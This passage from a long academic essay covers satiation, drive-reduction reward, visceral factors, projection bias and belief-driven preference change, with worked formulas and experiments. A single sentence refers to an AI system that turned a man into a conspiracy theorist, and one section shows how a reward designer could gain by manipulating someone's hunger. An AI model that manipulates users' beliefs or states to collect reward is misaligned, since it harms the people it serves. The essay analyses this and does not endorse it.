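| Preferences drift on every trip | 3.16 | 5.97 |
| Preferences change only past the satiation threshold | 1.98 | 3.35 |

Allowing preferences to drift on every trip barely helped, and the only models that predicted better than the one in the last row also had a threshold. Most soft-drink buyers had either very stable or very changeable preferences, while most yogurt buyers had changeable ones. Terui and colleagues conclude that shoppers have definite tastes that vary over time, rather than broad tastes that many brands would satisfy.

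This is good evidence that purchases shift abruptly, but weaker evidence that satiation causes the shifts. Terui and colleagues inferred the satiation score from purchases, without asking households whether they were tired of a yogurt. In their equation, the score changes by a random amount from trip to trip, and no term accounts for how much the household has bought. A new diet or a child's preferences could produce the same pattern. The corn-chip experiment avoids the problem of shared shopping because students were told to buy only for themselves, but its measure of satiation also came from purchases.

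The same disagreement appears in research on recommender systems. *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects* (2020) models a system that repeatedly chooses what to recommend. The reward from each item falls when the user consumes it and recovers when they take a break from it, so satiation is part of the state that the system has to plan around. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (2022) models the user's preferences themselves as changing. One of the processes it includes, hedonic adaptation, pulls preferences back towards a baseline whatever the system recommends.

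### Reward as the reduction of a drive

The models so far leave open why food should be worth more to a hungry animal. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, start from the body's need to keep glucose, temperature and other variables near a setpoint. They define the drive, D, as a measure of how far the internal state H is from the setpoint H*:

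D(H) = (Σᵢ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

Here hᵢ is the present level of the i-th variable, hᵢ* is its ideal level, and n and m determine how steeply drive grows with distance. The reward for an outcome is the amount by which it reduces drive:

r = D(before) − D(after).

If food is the only need, with n = 4 and m = 2, drive is the square of the shortfall. Consider an animal that is 10 units short and uses up nothing between meals of 4 units. Its first meal has a reward of 100 − 36, or 64. The second has a reward of 32, the third 0, and the fourth, which would take the animal further past the setpoint, −32. So this model does explain why someone might refuse free food.

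It also explains the results of McFarland's 1969 experiment with thirsty animals. The animals learned to peck a key that put water in their mouths, but not one that sent the same amount straight to their stomachs, though both routes quenched their thirst. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that animals use taste to estimate how much an outcome will reduce their drive. On this account, they estimate that water they can't taste will not reduce it at all, and they overestimate how much saccharin, which has no calories, will reduce it.

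Defining reward this way has a useful consequence when someone can influence another person's hunger. Write D₀ for the drive at the start, D₁ for the drive after one step, and so on up to D_w. The total reward without discounting is

(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … + (D_{w−1} − D_w) = D₀ − D_w.

Every drive between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they all cancel.

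Suppose D is 10 when a man is hungry and 0 when he is sated, and his host takes him on a long walk after lunch to make him hungry again. The walk has a reward of 0 − 10 and the next meal a reward of 10 − 0, so the host gains nothing overall. Under a plain rule of +10 for every meal eaten when hungry, the walk has a reward of 0 and the meal a reward of 10, so the host can keep gaining 10 by repeating the two indefinitely. Baucells and Sarin's model has a milder version of this problem. If the host could bring y down from 2 to 0 before the second helping, the helping's utility would rise from 1.04 to 2.00, and the formula would subtract nothing for the return of hunger.

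Without discounting, though, the total is the same whether the guest waits five minutes for his meal or all day. Keramati and Gutkin see this as a reason for animals to discount future rewards. With a discount factor δ below 1, and a path that ends at the setpoint, the total becomes

D₀ − (1 − δ)(D₁ + δD₂ + δ²D₃ + …).

D₀ is fixed, so maximising discounted reward also minimises the discounted sum of drives. If δ is 0.9, making the guest hungry and feeding him one step later gives a total discounted reward of −10 + 9 = −1. Feeding him five steps later gives about −4.1.

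This protection holds only if reward consists entirely of drive reduction. To explain why people overeat very palatable food, Keramati and Gutkin add a bonus T, independent of drive, for each serving. With this bonus and no discounting, making someone hungry and then feeding them gains T each time.

They also show that, when drive is the square of the distance, the bonus has the same effect on behaviour as raising the animal's setpoint or making it overestimate its hunger. With meals of 4 units and a T of 8, the equivalent change is one unit in either case. The same overeating could therefore come from an extra pleasure, a new target or a mistake about the body.

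Keramati and Gutkin assume a fixed setpoint and say their theory covers only rewards with a corresponding regulatory system. They leave social rewards and novelty for future work, and *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a review of the approach, still presents human motivation beyond physiological needs as a possible extension. Sensory-specific satiety is also hard for the theory to explain, since no obvious bodily need would make eating one food reduce the appetite for another of the same shape.

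### Arguments for and against a change of value

None of the usual reasons for saying that the eater's values stayed the same is enough by itself. The reasons are that his loss of appetite was predictable, that it will wear off by lunchtime, and that the same rule describes him throughout. Values can change predictably too, as when the person in Broome's example gradually comes to prefer comfort to excitement with age. Someone who loses their faith and later regains it has plausibly changed their values twice. And Carroll and colleagues proved that a single rule can describe any change if it may refer to the person's whole history.

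People can also predict satiation wrongly. Redden describes a study in which people expected to like an unfamiliar yogurt less after eating it every day for a week, but came to like it more.

A better argument rests on the eater's conditional preference to have a meal only if he is hungry. He already has this preference at eight, so he accepts that he won't want eggs at nine, and he would think it odd to regard losing his appetite as a threat to anything he cares about. Someone who eats a light lunch before a good dinner has the same attitude to their own satiation.

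Lasting boredom is a less clear case. The equation is the same as for breakfast, but if 99 per cent of someone's satiation with a song carries over each day, it takes about 69 days to halve, and if all of it carries over, they never recover. Whether this counts as a change of value depends on what they cared about. A listener who wanted only to enjoy music still wants that, and has lost a derived preference for one way of getting it. Someone who loved that particular song for its own sake seems to have lost more than a derived preference.

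The argument from advance acceptance is weakest for habits. Baucells and Sarin remark that parents usually try to keep their children from acquiring expensive or time-consuming ones. Hardly any parents worry in the same way about satiation, such as a child being full after breakfast.

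## Hunger, pain and craving

A conditional preference, such as wanting a meal only when hungry, largely explains why someone refuses a second breakfast. It doesn't explain why a heroin user relapses while believing that he is making a disastrous mistake, because no preference he would acknowledge favours taking the drug. Yet craving comes and goes with the state of the body much as hunger does. In *Out of Control*, Loewenstein (1996) classed both as visceral factors, along with thirst, sexual desire, pain, moods and emotions.

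Loewenstein gave visceral factors two defining features. They directly affect how good or bad a person feels, usually for the worse, and they make some goods and actions more desirable relative to others. Pain, for example, hurts and also makes painkillers more attractive. He wanted to explain why people act against what they see as their own interests, and he argued that they can do so without any change in their tastes.

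### How hunger and craving affect a choice

In Loewenstein's model, the value of a meal is v(x, a, t), where x is the food on offer, a is how hungry the person will be when eating it, and t is the wait. A second function, u, combines the values of different activities, such as dining out and dancing, and stays the same however hungry the person is. So far, hunger is just another variable in a fixed function, as Stigler and Becker would treat it.

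Loewenstein then distinguishes two values of the same meal. The actual value is the one the person's behaviour implies, and the desired value is the one the person considers to be in their own interest. Both can rise with hunger, since it makes sense to eat when hungry, but he proposes that the actual value rises faster, so the gap between them widens.

Suppose a hiker has promised to save the last sandwich for a friend, and keeping the promise is worth 15 to her. When she is slightly hungry, she values the sandwich at 5 and leaves it alone. After a day without food, she thinks it is worth 12, still too little to justify breaking her promise, but she acts as if it were worth 30 and eats it. The rise from 5 to 12 is an ordinary response to circumstances. Loewenstein attributes the other 18 to a loss of control. She could do all this while caring about the promise as much as she did that morning.

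He thinks people handle visceral factors sensibly at low intensities, as when someone who is a little sleepy leaves work early. Conflict is most obvious at intermediate intensities, when people put the alarm clock across the room because they expect to want to stay in bed. At the highest intensities they may not be deciding at all, for example when they fall asleep at the wheel.

Loewenstein also describes how visceral states narrow attention. Goods unrelated to the visceral factor lose their value. Cocaine users, for example, have reported that during a binge even sleep, money and loved ones stopped mattering. A hungry person becomes short-sighted about food. People in a strong visceral state also become more selfish, which is why interrogators have used hunger and lack of sleep to make prisoners betray their friends.

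If a prisoner betrayed his friends after interrogators had kept him awake for days, it would be strange to say that he had come to value them less. But some prisoners seem to have judged themselves almost that harshly. Irena Scherbakowa, who interviewed hundreds of victims of Stalin's terror, told Loewenstein that people who had given in to such methods might be especially haunted by it, because years later the methods seemed too mild to explain what they had done. Loewenstein thinks they had forgotten how strong the pressure was.

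Two experiments on hunger bear on the narrowing of attention. One, reported in *Hunger induced changes in food choice* (2010), compared hungry and full people as they chose between pairs of snacks that differed in how much the person liked them, how large they were and how soon they were available. Hunger lowered the weight people gave to taste and raised the weight they gave to getting the snack at once. If hunger had doubled the value of every snack, the relative weights would have stayed the same. But the result doesn't show that hunger gave people a new value, because a person who wants to stop being hungry has good reason to care more about speed and less about taste.

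The other experiment, described in the Psychonomic Society's *You are not yourself when you're hungry*, included rewards that would not have relieved hunger. People either fasted for ten hours or ate in the two hours before the test. They then made 35 choices like "five chocolate bars now or ten in four hours", with delays of up to a year. Hunger made people less willing to wait for food, and about a quarter of the effect carried over to other rewards.

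This spillover is a problem for Loewenstein's account, because he expected hunger not to affect choices between immediate and delayed money if the money couldn't buy food. It is also harder to justify as a response to circumstances, since getting those other rewards sooner would not have made anyone less hungry. But the spillover disappears when people eat, and a temporary loss of patience is weak evidence that they have changed what they ultimately care about.

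### Loewenstein's reasons for separating visceral factors from tastes

Loewenstein accepts that one could formally treat visceral factors as inputs into tastes, but he gives four reasons for thinking this would hide important differences.

One is that a change in a visceral factor makes someone better or worse off even if they consume exactly the same things. He says it is an abstract philosophical question whether someone would be better off with different tastes, but obvious whether they would be better off without pain. In Broome's terms, pain is an object of people's preferences as well as a cause of them. A woman who asks for an anaesthetic in labour is trying to get rid of something she disliked all along, so her request doesn't have to come from a new taste.

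This works well for pain, but it leaves part of the case unexplained. She disliked pain before labour too, yet she ranked a birth without an anaesthetic above a birth without pain. To explain why her ranking reversed without a change of taste, we have to add either that she had underestimated the pain or that the pain now affects her choice out of proportion to how bad she thinks it is.

Behaviour can also fail to match feeling. Loewenstein retells the neuroscientist Karl Pribram's case of a woman who had gained more than a hundred pounds since brain surgery. She told her examiners that she was not hungry and did not want a steak. Minutes later she saw other patients eating lunch, pushed them aside and stuffed food into her mouth with both hands. She acted as a hungry person would but, as far as she could report, without the unpleasant feeling that is supposed to distinguish hunger from a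 taste.

Loewenstein also points out that visceral factors vary predictably with outside circumstances, such as the time since the last meal, and imply no permanent change in how a person is disposed to behave. He thinks changes in preferences come from slow experience and reflection, usually take people by surprise, and last. Addiction fits both descriptions. Each craving passes, but the tendency to crave is acquired through experience and lasts, so a former user can crave the drug again years later when he meets the people he used to take it with. If only the cravings themselves are visceral, the lasting tendency needs some other classification, and it looks much like a taste.

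Loewenstein also says that visceral factors typically change faster than tastes, but this has similar exceptions. Tastes can change quickly too, as when one bad oyster puts someone off oysters for years. Depression, which Loewenstein himself counts as a visceral factor, can last for months. He discusses the writer William Styron, who felt an almost overwhelming desire to kill himself while depressed, recognised that this was not in his interest, and sought psychiatric help. Styron's desire seems to differ from a change of values because he disagreed with it, and its duration has little to do with the difference.

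His remaining reason comes from neuroscience. He follows Pribram in holding that chemical regulation in the core of the brain maintains the states people experience as hunger, thirst or sleepiness. Tastes, by contrast, consist of information in memory about how desirable different goods and activities are.

An experiment that Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge published in 2013 supports part of this contrast. They taught rats that when a lever appeared, intensely salty water would be squirted into their mouths, and the rats learned to avoid the lever. Robinson and Berridge then used drugs to deprive the rats of sodium. When the lever next appeared, the rats went straight to it and nibbled it, although salt at that strength had always tasted disgusting to them.

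The rats' memory and their bodily state clearly made separate contributions. The rats seem to have remembered that the lever led to salt, while their need for sodium determined how much they wanted it. If a taste were a stored record of how desirable something is, their record for this lever would have been bad, and they would have kept away until they had tasted the salt again and found it good. The lasting part of their motivation was therefore something like a disposition to want salt when short of it. This resembles the eater's conditional preference, except that the rats had never been short of salt and could hardly have endorsed the disposition in advance.

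Even a clear difference in mechanism would not settle whether a person's values had changed, since values must have some mechanism too. Loewenstein also allows in a note that tastes and visceral factors shape each other. A liking for barbecued chicken may make someone hungry at the smell of charcoal and tomato sauce, and the pleasure of eating the chicken then strengthens the liking.

His four contrasts describe hunger well but addiction poorly. Near the end of the paper, he suggests finding a person's tastes another way, by consulting the "far-sighted self", the person's own assessment of their interests with the effect of visceral factors removed as far as possible. He observes that this assessment is much more constant over time. It is also prone to error, because people who are not hungry or in pain are poor judges of what being hungry or in pain will be like.

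### Choosing for a different appetite

Read and van Leeuwen (1998), in *Predicting Hunger*, tested how well people allow for a change in appetite. They offered employees of banks, shops, a hospital and other workplaces in Amsterdam a free snack, to be delivered at a stated time a week later. The employees could choose fruit or an unhealthy snack, such as a chocolate bar or crisps. Some chose just after lunch and others late in the afternoon, and delivery was set for one of the same two times. On the delivery day, the experimenters let everyone choose again.

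The results cover 200 people, 50 in each group. The last column gives the percentage of those who had first chosen fruit but took an unhealthy snack on the day.

| When choosing | When eating | Chose unhealthy a week ahead | Switched from fruit on the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry | Hungry | 78% | 82% |
| Full | Hungry | 56% | 82% |
| Hungry | Full | 42% | 69% |
| Full | Full | 26% | 62% |

People allowed for their future appetite. Those who were hungry when they chose were much less likely to order an unhealthy snack for a time when they would be full than for a time when they would be hungry. But their appetite when choosing also affected what they ordered. Among people ordering for a time when they would be full, 42 per cent of those who were already hungry chose an unhealthy snack, compared with 26 per cent of those who were not.

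Read and van Leeuwen judged hunger by the time of day, so the "hungry" groups may also have been more tired. In a later bidding study, Geoffrey Fisher and Antonio Rangel (2014) varied hunger both when people decided and when they ate. Hungry people bid 20 cents too much for a snack they would eat when full, and full people bid 19 cents too little for one they would eat when hungry.

A similar effect appears with craving. *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility* (Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin, 2003) describes an experiment by Giordano and colleagues with heroin addicts who came to a clinic for buprenorphine, a maintenance drug similar to methadone. The addicts chose between extra buprenorphine and extra cash, which they would receive at a visit five days later. Half of them chose just before that day's dose and half just after it. Those who chose before it valued the extra drug almost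 twice as much.

### A formula for projection bias

Loewenstein and colleagues use the term "projection bias" for the tendency to exaggerate how much one's future tastes will resemble one's present ones. People generally know which way their tastes will change, but they underestimate how much.

Let u(c, s) be the utility of consuming c in state s, where the state might be how hungry someone is. A person now in state s′ predicts that in state s they will get

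ũ(c, s | s′) = (1 − α) u(c, s) + α u(c, s′).

The number α, between 0 and 1, measures the bias. If α is 0, the prediction is correct, and if α is 1, the person expects to feel exactly as they do now.

Suppose a chocolate bar is worth 10 to someone when hungry and 2 when full, and α is 0.5. When she is hungry and ordering for a time when she will be full, she predicts

0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 10 = 6.

If an apple is worth 4 to her whether she is hungry or full, she orders the chocolate and, when the time comes, wishes she had ordered the apple. A full person predicting what the bar will be worth when hungry also arrives at 6, which is too low, because the true value is 10.

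The results from Amsterdam roughly fit the formula. Suppose the two groups whose appetite stayed the same show what people really want when hungry and when full. Unhealthy choices then differ by 78 − 26, or 52 percentage points, between the two states. Hungry people ordering for a full moment were 16 points too high, which is about 0.3 of the difference. Full people ordering for a hungry moment were 22 points too low, or about 0.4. (These are only rough guides to α, because percentages of people are not utilities.)

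Loewenstein and colleagues suggest reading the results in this way, but one finding makes that doubtful. Of the people who were full on both occasions and had ordered fruit, 62 per cent switched to an unhealthy snack on the day. Their appetite was much the same as a week earlier, so neither hunger nor a failure to foresee it can explain the switch. Read and van Leeuwen attribute it to the extra weight that people give to immediate pleasure, which is a rival explanation for many reversals that seem to be caused by visceral states. If they are right, the orders placed a week ahead may reflect what people think they ought to eat as well as what they want when full.

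The formula simplifies by applying the same α to every state, although Loewenstein and colleagues note that a person might predict her hungry preferences well when she is full but fail to predict her full preferences when she is hungry. It also assumes that the person is unaware of the bias, although some shoppers know that they buy too much on an empty stomach.

### Mistakes about oneself and conflicts with oneself

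The woman who orders chocolate for a moment when she will be full has the same utility function, u(c, s), all along, but she is wrong about how much utility the chocolate will give her next week. Her mistake is factual, like that of the man who takes petrol for gin, but it is about herself. If someone convinced her of how little she will want the chocolate, she would order the apple. If her hungry self and her full self really had different values, they would still disagree after that correction.

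Loewenstein and colleagues describe hunger as a change of taste, although Loewenstein had insisted seven years earlier that hunger is not a taste. The disagreement is more about the word "taste" than about the facts, because in both papers hunger is a variable in a function that stays the same.

A choice made in advance doesn't show whether the person has made a mistake. Someone might correctly foresee that he will be full and still want the chocolate delivered, because he judges next week's snack by the standards he has while hungry, as in the model of breakfast with two reward functions. The buprenorphine results fit either explanation. The addicts who had not had their dose may have predicted a stronger need in five days, or they may have cared more about the drug regardless of when they would receive it.

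One way to tell these apart is to ask people for predictions and pay them for accuracy. Van Boven, Dunning and Loewenstein did this in 2000 with coffee mugs. People generally demand more to give up a mug than they would pay to get one. Owners asked for $6.37 on average, and buyers offered $1.85. The owners guessed that buyers would offer $3.93, and the buyers guessed that owners would ask for $4.39. Each guess was too close to the guesser's own price, by a little under half the difference between the actual prices.

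These people were predicting the behaviour of others. Loewenstein and Adler asked people to predict their own selling price for a mug before they received it, and they also guessed too low. Owning a mug is very different from being hungry or in pain, but the experiments show that people can have false beliefs about how a change in their situation will alter what they want.

Smokers make similar mistakes. Of American high school students who smoked less than a cigarette a day, 15 per cent predicted that they might still be smoking in five years, but 42 per cent were. Heavy smokers were more accurate, with 68 per cent predicting it and 80 per cent still smoking at least half a pack a day. Loewenstein and colleagues acknowledge that some of the error may come from overconfidence about self-control.

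A person can also predict a change correctly and still be in conflict. Ulysses knew what he would want when he heard the Sirens, and he had his men tie him to the mast so that he could not act on it. Read and van Leeuwen compare the people in Amsterdam who were hungry both times to smokers who promise to quit after one last cigarette. Such smokers know exactly how strong the desire is, because they feel it now, but they ask their future selves for restraint that they will not yet show.

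### Who should decide in labour

Christensen-Szalanski asked expectant women to make a non-binding choice about anaesthesia during childbirth, and most said they wanted to do without it. Most of them changed their minds once they were in pain. He attributed this to the way people discount the future. Loewenstein objects that discounting should have led some women to change their minds as the birth approached, but none did so before labour began. He concludes that the women had given too little weight to pain they could not yet feel.

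Women who had given birth before also changed their minds. People remember pain badly, which may be why experience had not corrected the error. In a 1993 study by Stephen Morley, 59 per cent of people could recall at least some aspect of how an earlier pain had felt, the rest could recall nothing of the sensation, and nobody felt the pain again while remembering it. Studies of labour pain are evenly divided on whether women remember it accurately.

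We have good reason to listen to the woman in labour. Only she knows what the pain is like at the moment of decision, she has to bear it, and her earlier plan probably rested on an underestimate of it. Loewenstein's theory doesn't imply that she has lost control, since he says that it makes sense to take painkillers when in pain. On his theory, she has lost control only to the extent that the actual value of relief exceeds the value she herself would put on it, and asking for an anaesthetic doesn't show that it does.

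On the other side, pain narrows attention. If she wanted to avoid an anaesthetic for a reason that still matters to her, such as a religious conviction, the pain may keep her from giving that reason the weight she thinks it deserves. Christensen-Szalanski also found that a month after the birth the women again preferred to avoid anaesthesia, so the wish she had before labour seems to be the more constant one.

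The return to the earlier preference is weaker evidence than it looks. A month later, a woman is again free of pain and has started to forget it, so she may be making the same error as before. If the two judgements share a bias, their agreement isn't enough reason to favour them over the one she made in pain. The later judgement would count for more if she clearly remembered how bad the pain had been and still wished she had gone without pain relief.

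Similar doubts apply to the instructions people write for their medical care in case they become seriously ill. In a 1988 study that Loewenstein and colleagues cite, 10 per cent of healthy people said they would accept a gruelling course of chemotherapy to live three months longer, compared with 42 per cent of people who had cancer. If the healthy people were mispredicting, they might write instructions refusing treatment that they would later want. However, the study compared different people, and some of the difference could reflect a real change in what people value near death. Sick people's views can also change quickly. Among 168 cancer patients in end-of-life care, the will to live moved by an average of 30 per cent within 12 hours.

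### Who should decide in withdrawal

A person in withdrawal is in pain too, and has the same advantage of knowing what it is like. It is less clear that he disagrees with his sober self. Loewenstein quotes an account of Charlie T, a former heroin addict, who rushed out to find the drug even though he knew at the time that it was disastrous for him. Anyone who stopped him would have overridden his craving, but would have been acting on a judgement he held at that moment.

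Loewenstein also points to an asymmetry in how people plan. Someone may put the alarm clock across the room every night, but in the morning they rarely disable it to help tomorrow's sleepy self. He takes this as evidence that there is no second self with its own motives, only a visceral factor that acts from time to time. This is persuasive for oversleeping, but less so for a drug user who arranges his life around the drug. A user in withdrawal may also sincerely judge that relief is worth the consequences.

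The sober person can be unreasonable too. Loewenstein mentions drinkers who take Antabuse, a drug that makes them violently ill if they drink, and smokers who have a last cigarette before setting off into the wilderness without any. He suspects that they find it easy to impose such misery on themselves because future pain seems unreal to them, though people usually admire their foresight. A treatment plan that someone agrees to just after a dose may be harsher than they would accept if they could imagine the craving. The buprenorphine experiment doesn't show whether the addicts who had not had their dose overvalued the extra drug or those who had just had it undervalued it.

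Read and van Leeuwen propose that choices with delayed consequences should be based on the preferences the person will have when the consequences occur. In childbirth, this principle favours the woman's preferences during labour, because that is when she gets most of the benefit of an anaesthetic. With heroin, it tends to favour the person's preferences when sober, because a dose brings relief for hours and may cause harm for years.

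The principle has difficulty with wishes that are not about how an experience will feel. A woman may want to give birth without an anaesthetic for its own sake or because of what it will mean to her afterwards, and then her preferences during labour are not the only relevant ones. The principle can also become circular, since another dose of heroin may determine whether the user is sober or addicted in five years, and so which preferences he will have when the consequences arrive. The same difficulty arises in the case of the man whom an AI system turned into a conspiracy theorist.

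An error is easier to deal with if the person can correct it in advance. A woman who has given birth before may not be able to recall the pain, but she can remember that she asked for an anaesthetic. If she expects to ask again and still tells her doctors to hold her to her plan to go without one, she is in the position of Ulysses, and her plan has a much better claim to be followed than if she had expected never to ask.

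## Changes of belief

A man who is about to drink petrol by mistake is perhaps the clearest example of someone who can reverse a choice without a change of value. He is wrong only about what is in his glass, and correcting him changes nothing in his body. A woman who plans to give birth without an anaesthetic, by contrast, may be wrong about how she will feel.

In *Internal and external reasons*, Bernard Williams describes a man who wants a gin and tonic and believes that a bottle of petrol contains gin. Williams says the man has no reason to mix the petrol with tonic and drink it, although he thinks he does, and drinking it would be rational relative to his false belief. Williams also noticed that we can describe the man's desire either as a desire to drink what is in this bottle, which depends on the false belief and disappears with it, or as a desire to drink gin, which survives. On the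 second description, the man was wrong only to think that this bottle would satisfy his desire.

### How information changes a preference

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey gave a rule that explains how the man's preference can change while his desire for gin does not. The desirability of an option is the average of the desirabilities of the ways it could turn out, each weighted by its probability given the option:

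Des(p) = Σᵢ Des(pᵢ) · P(pᵢ | p)

Here p is a proposition, such as "I drink this", and the pᵢ are mutually exclusive ways for it to be true, such as "I drink this and it is gin". Suppose gin is worth 10 to him, petrol −100 (a milder figure than the one used earlier) and leaving the glass alone 0. When he is 99 per cent sure of gin, drinking is worth

0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × (−100) = 8.9.

When he is only 10 per cent sure, it is worth

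0.10 × 10 + 0.90 × (−100) = −89.

He does better to drink only if he is more than about 91 per cent sure. Gin is worth 10 and petrol −100 throughout.

The probabilities are conditional on the option, so the rule also covers beliefs about what an act leads to. A smoker who learns that smoking shortens lives may value cigarettes and a long life exactly as before. But she now assigns a higher probability to dying early if she smokes, which gives the worst outcome more weight in her average.

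In Leonard Savage's older theory, the utility of each ultimate outcome stays fixed when beliefs change. He kept this utility separate from the expected utility of an act. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, this works only if the description of an outcome includes everything that matters to its value. For example, "I drink lemonade" is an incomplete description, because lemonade is better on a hot day than on a cold one.

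Jeffrey needs no ultimate outcomes, since the value of each pᵢ can itself be an average. The 10 for gin might come from a 90 per cent chance that the man is free all evening, when gin is worth 12, and a 10 per cent chance that he has to drive, when it is worth −8. If he then remembers that he is driving, the number for gin drops from 10 to −8. Hardly anyone would call that a change of value, so his values can't be the numbers at whatever level of detail we happened to choose. They must be the numbers attached to more specific descriptions. Richard Bradley, who doubts that any preference is independent of belief, would presumably doubt that the descriptions ever become specific enough.

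### Models of belief-driven change

In *Becker’s thesis and three models of preference change* (2009), Bradley examined Becker's claim that economists can explain behaviour in general with fixed and universal tastes. He compared three models of preference change, which differ in what they allow to change.

| Model | Information | Prior beliefs | Fundamental desires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical conditioning | Changes | Fixed | Fixed |
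| Jeffrey conditioning | Changes | Change | Fixed |
| Generalised conditioning | Changes | Change | Change |

In classical conditioning, someone who learns E gives any other proposition X the probability she previously gave it on the supposition that E, written C(X | E). Jeffrey's version allows for evidence that leaves her uncertain. If her probabilities for a set of mutually exclusive possibilities E₁, E₂ and so on have shifted, then

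C_new(X) = Σᵢ C(X | Eᵢ) · C_new(Eᵢ).

Suppose the drinker thinks there is a 2 per cent chance of gin if the glass smells of petrol and a 99.5 per cent chance if it doesn't. If he is certain that he smells petrol, drinking is worth about −98. If he has a cold and is only 60 per cent sure of the smell, the probability of gin is 0.6 × 0.02 + 0.4 × 0.995, or 0.41, and drinking is worth about −55.

Becker could accept either of these ways of learning, because both leave fundamental desires unchanged. Neither way can describe a man who stops liking gin. Generalised conditioning can, but it fits both explanations of why he left his glass untouched.

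Bradley's *The kinematics of belief and desire* (2007) treats preference change as Jeffrey treated belief change, rather than as a mechanical output of intrinsic desires and information. Grüne-Yanoff objects in *Preference change and conservatism* that Bradley's model is unrealistic and omits an important mechanism of change.

In *From Belief Change to Preference Change*, Lang and van der Torre use rankings instead of numbers. In their main example, someone wants to eat the sushi on a plate until he learns that it contains old fish. They give him two rankings of possible worlds, one by preference and one by plausibility, and the news changes only the plausibility ranking.

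| Possible world | Preference | Plausible before the news? | Plausible after it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eats, fish is fresh | Best | Yes | No |
| Doesn't eat, fish is fresh | Middle | Yes | No |
| Doesn't eat, fish is old | Middle | No | Yes |
| Eats, fish is old | Worst | No | Yes |

On one definition they consider, he prefers eating if the most plausible world in which he eats ranks above the most plausible world in which he doesn't. This means comparing fresh sushi with no sushi before the news, and old sushi with no sushi afterwards. His preference for eating therefore reverses, while his ranking of the four worlds stays the same.

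Lang and van der Torre note that the answer depends on the modeller's vocabulary. If it has a term for eating but none for freshness, his ranking of worlds does change. The breakfast case raised the same difficulty.

Lang and van der Torre also list preference changes with other causes. Someone may no longer want to go for a walk when it rains because the world and his beliefs about it have changed. They think a person who grows tired of one brand of mustard and begins to like another has changed tastes, though Stigler and Becker would look for another explanation. In another example, Alice is looking for a flat and cares more about price than quality until she wins ten million dollars in a lottery. Lang and van der Torre think we can attribute her change either to the world or to her tastes, depending on whether we treat her as part of the world. An engineer makes much the same choice when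 deciding whether appetite belongs to the state s or the cognitive state θ.

Lang and van der Torre show that, without extra assumptions about how people revise their beliefs, even news that a person already expected can reverse a preference in this way. Their counterexample is abstract, but an everyday case fits it. A host wants to ring a friend to remind him about dinner. She expects to ring him and expects him to come, but thinks he would forget if she didn't ring. Then a colleague of his mentions that he is coming. She already expected that, but she no longer wants to ring because she now thinks he will come either way.

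Other logicians have modelled changes that don't begin with learning a fact. In *Deontic Logic and Preference Change*, van Benthem and Liu model accepting new laws as well as learning new facts. *Preference, priorities and belief* derives preferences from an ordered list of priorities, so its logic can distinguish two reasons why Alice might switch flats. She might learn that the rent on one has gone up, or she might start to put quality above price.

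To use any of these models, we first have to decide which of a person's attitudes are beliefs. This is hard when people find out what they like by trying things, and harder when they come to believe that something is wrong.

### Learning by experience

Someone who has never eaten durian, a strong-smelling fruit, may not know whether she would like it. *Preference Discovery* takes up the economist Charles Plott's 1996 suggestion that people may have to discover their tastes by consuming things. Until they do, they may choose badly by their own standards.

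On this view, whether she likes durian is an unknown fact about her, much as the petrol was an unknown fact about the glass. Suppose she sees a 30 per cent chance that she would like it, making a portion worth 8 to her, and a 70 per cent chance that she would dislike it, making a portion worth −4. Her first portion has an expected worth of −0.4, but if she could have another tomorrow, trying it today is worth 2 (−0.4 + 0.3 × 8), because she will eat the second portion only if she liked the first. If she does like it, the expected worth of a portion rises from −0.4 to 8 without any change in what she wants from food.

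This explanation works only if she was disposed to like durian before she tried it. The people in Redden's yogurt example, who liked it more after a week, may have been discovering a liking they already had, but it is at least as natural to say that eating the yogurt produced the liking. Dietrich and List, in *A model of non-informational preference change* (2011), argue that models based on information alone cannot account for such changes.

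Even if the liking was there all along, it is odd to treat tasting like any other source of information, because no description would have told her the same thing. The philosopher L. A. Paul uses durian as a small example of an experience that teaches people something they could not have learned without it. In her 2014 book *Transformative Experience*, she argues that some of the largest decisions also involve such experiences. A couple deciding whether to have a first child can't know what being that child's parents will be like, so they can't find the value of parenthood by imagining it. They would lack some of the desirabilities that Jeffrey's rule requires, however good their probabilities were.

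The couple could try to rely on other parents' reports. If 80 per cent of similar parents rate parenthood at 20 and the rest rate it at −10, the average is 14, and the couple can calculate this without knowing how parenthood feels. But Paul thinks that becoming a parent can also change what people care about most, in which case the ratings would come from people whom parenthood had already changed. The couple would be in the same position as Broome when he compared his own life with the one he would have had as a financial adviser.

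A new father who turns down a promotion may have learned how good it is to spend time with his daughter, or he may have begun to care about something that meant nothing to him before. Probably both have happened. Jeffrey's rule gives no way to determine how much each contributed to the change, and the father may not be able to tell either.

### Coming to believe that something is wrong

A man stops eating pork when he learns that farmed pigs suffer much more than he had thought. He already cared about animal suffering, so his case resembles the drinker's. His wife has known the facts for years but keeps eating pork until an argument convinces her that it is wrong to cause such suffering for a meal. She also has a new belief, but hers is about what is good or right.

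Some philosophers would say that her values changed because her beliefs did, since they think wanting something is just believing it is good. David Lewis attacked a version of this view in *Desire as belief* (1988). He was defending the thesis, associated with David Hume, that desire alone moves people to act and beliefs only guide them in satisfying their desires.

According to the view Lewis attacked, the desire-as-belief thesis, a rational person desires a thing exactly as much as she believes it to be good. In symbols,

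V(A) = C(Å),

where V(A) is her desire for A on a scale from 0 to 1, Å is the proposition that A is good, and C is her degree of belief. Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, restate his argument in a short form. It needs one further premise, which they call invariance: learning that A is true should not change how much she desires A. Jeffrey's rule makes this plausible, because the desirability of A is already an average over the ways things could be if A were true. The argument then goes as follows:

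1. After she learns A, her desire for A equals C(Å | A), by the desire-as-belief thesis.
2. By invariance, her desire for A is the same as it was before, when it equalled C(Å).
3. So C(Å | A) = C(Å), meaning that she must treat the truth of A and the goodness of A as independent.

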